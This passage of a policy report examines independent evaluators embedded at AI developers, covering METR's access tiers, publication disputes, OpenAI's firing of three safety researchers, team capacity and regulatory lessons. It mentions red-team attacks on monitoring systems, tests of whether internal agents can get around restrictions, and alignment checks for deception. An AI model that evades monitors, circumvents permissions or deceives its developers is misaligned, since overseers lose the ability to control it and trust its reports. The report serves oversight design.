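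METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions | None reported in October |
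| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish once the review was finished.

A trial period is reasonable because a company needs to find out whether a new evaluator can keep information confidential. But Anthropic decides which evaluators to promote, so an evaluator that hopes for promotion has a reason to write a mild first report, and Anthropic can still block a harsh one. It would be safer for someone outside Anthropic to decide promotions, using a published test of how well evaluators handle confidential information.

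### The dispute over publication

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control by the company. OpenAI promised them editorial independence a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the people familiar with the matter said that by 8 October Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed.

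Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

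The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Anthropic did want control over some evaluators' reports, and its first tier still gives it that control. Some of OpenAI's influence may come through the definition of "confidential". Reuters saw a model evaluation contract that barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Under a clause like that, a company can object to each important fact as confidential, so it doesn't need the right to approve the report.

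The companies' fear of leaks has some basis. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Proposals in the talks included having company employees watch embedded evaluators as they work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The ban would reduce the risk of leaks, but so few people can do this job that it would make evaluators harder to find. Supervision is worse, because a nervous engineer is unlikely to speak freely to an evaluator while a colleague listens.

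METR seems to have seen this problem. On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It also promised that its report on Anthropic would describe the scope of its work, its access, and any other limitations.

In September evaluators had already set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Anthropic's third tier largely meets the first two conditions, except for the categories that are off limits. Its first tier fails on publication. The most obvious way for a company to retaliate against an evaluator is to let the arrangement lapse, and nothing in the reported terms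 would prevent that.

### Accenture and Anthropic

Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Faculty's planned work includes evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and checking whether they behave as intended. Accenture is the evaluator that Anthropic pays and does other business with.

Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, so independence and transparency are critical. He is right, but critics doubt that the current arrangements provide either. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, warned that companies can use access as leverage over what evaluators report. Her warning also applies to unpaid evaluators, but an evaluator that sells services to the company has more to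 lose.

Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, Clubic reports. Accenture is so large that it could probably lose Anthropic's evaluation fee without much harm, so it may pass a narrow test of financial independence. But it might also lose its other business with Anthropic if it wrote a harsh report. The two companies could answer much of the criticism by publishing the value of all contracts between them, including any payments that depend on Accenture's clients buying Anthropic's products.

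METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money. But it still relies on AI companies for free access to models, and donors can't buy it access to unreleased ones. By Anthropic's standard, that looks like a mild form of operational dependence.

There is also an argument for paying evaluators, since donations may not cover permanent teams at every large developer and a secure income lets an evaluator employ specialists. But the pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that the money should come from a fund the company doesn't control. Faculty, the evaluator with the closest commercial ties, is also new to this role, and it will need Anthropic's approval to publish if Anthropic treats it like other new evaluators.

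### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.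 He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company gave no further details. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. In an open letter, the researchers urged the company to keep working with outside evaluators, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

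Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may have good reasons for not publishing the details of a disciplinary case, and an employee can sincerely believe he followed the rules when he didn't. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. The joint METR and Redwood report on OpenAI's monitoring appeared two weeks later. That is weak evidence against this fear, because the testing may have taken place before the dismissals.

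Whoever is right, the dispute affects other employees. An engineer at OpenAI who gets a question from METR now knows that a colleague whose job was to talk to METR says he lost that job for doing so. If she isn't sure what she may say, it is safer to say less. Wang made this point publicly, and the three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

A company could reduce the uncertainty by giving every employee a written list of what evaluators may see and naming a person to ask about doubtful cases. Anthropic took a first step by encouraging its staff to treat METR's team like colleagues. If a company dismisses someone who has been talking to a regulator's observer, it should have to show the regulator, in confidence, the evidence for its reasons.

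### Google and the other developers

Google does not appear to have announced an embedded assessment of its own since October. Google and Meta did share models for METR's exercise in February and March 2026, but this let METR study only the models, not how either company works from day to day. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for embedded assessments. Google, Meta and xAI also signed the White House accord, which calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how to carry it out.

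In October, Anthropic was in talks with Hugging Face about having it serve as an evaluator. Hugging Face has an unusual qualification, as it was the victim of the most serious incident of the summer. Because it hosts models from many developers, it would also need to disclose its commercial interests.

### Are six people enough?

Jacob Krell, the security specialist who warned of sampling error, thinks six people cannot audit a company like Anthropic. He told Global Security Mag that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and methods developed over decades. METR's six evaluators will have to read an employee's share of risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results while they design their own evaluations. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. He would treat their findings as pilot results and wants the number of embedded evaluators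 to grow as the models become more capable. John Strand, who owns another security firm, told the same publication that the arrangement was the oversight people had been asking for and that he hoped it would become standard.

Six people each working 1,800 hours a year would have 10,800 hours between them, more than five times the roughly 2,000 hours of direct inspection that the NRC's baseline gave a typical nuclear site with two reactors before the recent cuts. This comparison overstates METR's relative capacity, because the NRC's figure leaves out preparation and other office work. NRC inspectors also follow established procedures at plants that change slowly, while METR has to invent many of its methods. A single incident at OpenAI produced more than a million messages.

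Whether six is enough depends on what they are supposed to cover. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, propose a minimum of three areas:

- **Monitoring of internal agents.** Evaluators would check whether the monitors cover the activity that matters and flag harmful behaviour, and whether anyone then reviews the flags properly.
- **Security controls and permissions.** They would examine the restrictions on internal agents and test whether the agents can get around them.
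- **Alignment.** They would test models throughout their development for behaviour such as deception, and judge whether current training methods will still work on more capable models.

Under the GovAI proposal, evaluators would cover these areas continuously and report publicly at least every quarter, listing any earlier recommendations the company had not yet dealt with. A serious incident or major change would lead to a separate investigation. The company would make one senior employee formally accountable for its response and would report regularly on its progress. Where continuous assessment isn't yet feasible, Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic reviews with flexible end dates, but only as an interim measure.

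A team of six has 78 person-weeks in a 13-week quarter, or 26 for each of GovAI's three areas. The exercise on OpenAI's monitoring took six person-weeks, so a team of METR's size could produce a substantial quarterly report on all three areas if nothing went wrong. A serious incident could use up much of the quarter, and the evaluators would have little time left for the company's tests of cyber or biological risks, which GovAI's minimum doesn't include. Six people can't cover the whole company, as Krell says, but they don't need to if they choose their subjects themselves and report what they left out.

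Major releases come about as often as the quarterly reports, but a report might appear weeks after the release it concerns. The evaluators would need a way to issue a short warning before the release. Charnock and colleagues expect the work to need several organisations eventually, as it spreads to more areas, such as the protection of model weights or compliance with promises to slow down.

### Where the arrangements fall short

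The table compares the assessments of 2026 with five things a regulator needs from observation.

| Task | Attacks on monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI | Investigation at OpenAI | Speed assessment at Anthropic | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of access | By invitation | By invitation; no access to the model involved | By invitation; wide access to data | By agreement; close to an employee's, with three exclusions |
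| Independence | METR takes no fee but needs future access | Same; fear of deterring invitations affected the report | METR takes no fee but needs future access | Same; team kept apart from METR's other work |
| Choice of what is seen | Only part of the monitoring at Anthropic | Fuller transcripts only after the investigators objected | Company supplied the data; METR interviewed staff | Potentially wide; no results yet to judge it by |
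| Separate judgement | Strong; testers ran their own attacks | Own analysis; wording changed after company comments | Own estimate; company redacted most of the key evidence | No company veto; narrower redactions |
| Power to act | None | None | None | None |

The evaluators did best at forming a separate judgement. They found faults that the companies had missed, and METR publicly contradicted Anthropic's account of its own speed. The weakest entries are in the first and last rows, because neither nonprofit could require the companies to let it in or to respond.

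After the speed report came out, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", based on her reading of the report and of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets out what precautions Anthropic's more capable models require. McCandlish had said that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy. Cotra was giving her own view of her colleagues' work and may have misread the threshold. But even if all of METR agreed with her, Anthropic would still decide whether its rule applied.

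### What a regulator could take over

A regulator could copy much of Anthropic's agreement with METR. The agreement defines access by comparison with the company's own risk assessors and names the exclusions in advance, which leaves less to argue about later. The separation inside METR would also suit a regulator that sends people to competing developers. Short attacks on a company's monitoring take few enough resources to repeat every few months with different testers.

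METR's statement on redactions should become standard. Every published assessment should list the important evidence and show which pieces the company removed and how much the conclusions depend on them. A regulator could also routinely compare the private and public versions of a company's risk report, as METR did. This comparison requires no new tests, and the public would learn whether a reassuring report leaves out something worrying.

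A regulator would need a legal right to enter, so that its observers wouldn't have to worry about being invited back. It should choose and pay any outside evaluators itself. It should also receive an unredacted copy of every assessment and have a second expert check the conclusions against the evidence withheld from the public. Under GovAI's proposal, officials would receive largely unredacted reports only in exceptional cases. That limit makes sense while evaluators work at the company's invitation, but a regulator with a duty of secrecy doesn't need it.

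The observers would also have to attend the company's own evaluations. METR's team may already be able to do this, but none of its published work shows how Anthropic's staff choose risks, try to draw out a model's abilities or argue over a borderline score. A regulator could begin by attending one evaluation for each major model, and prepare by reading the company's internal messages and logs.

Finally, if an assessment suggests that a developer has crossed one of its own thresholds, the developer should have to respond within two weeks, either by accepting the finding or by explaining in writing why it is wrong. The regulator should then decide who is right before the next hold point opens.
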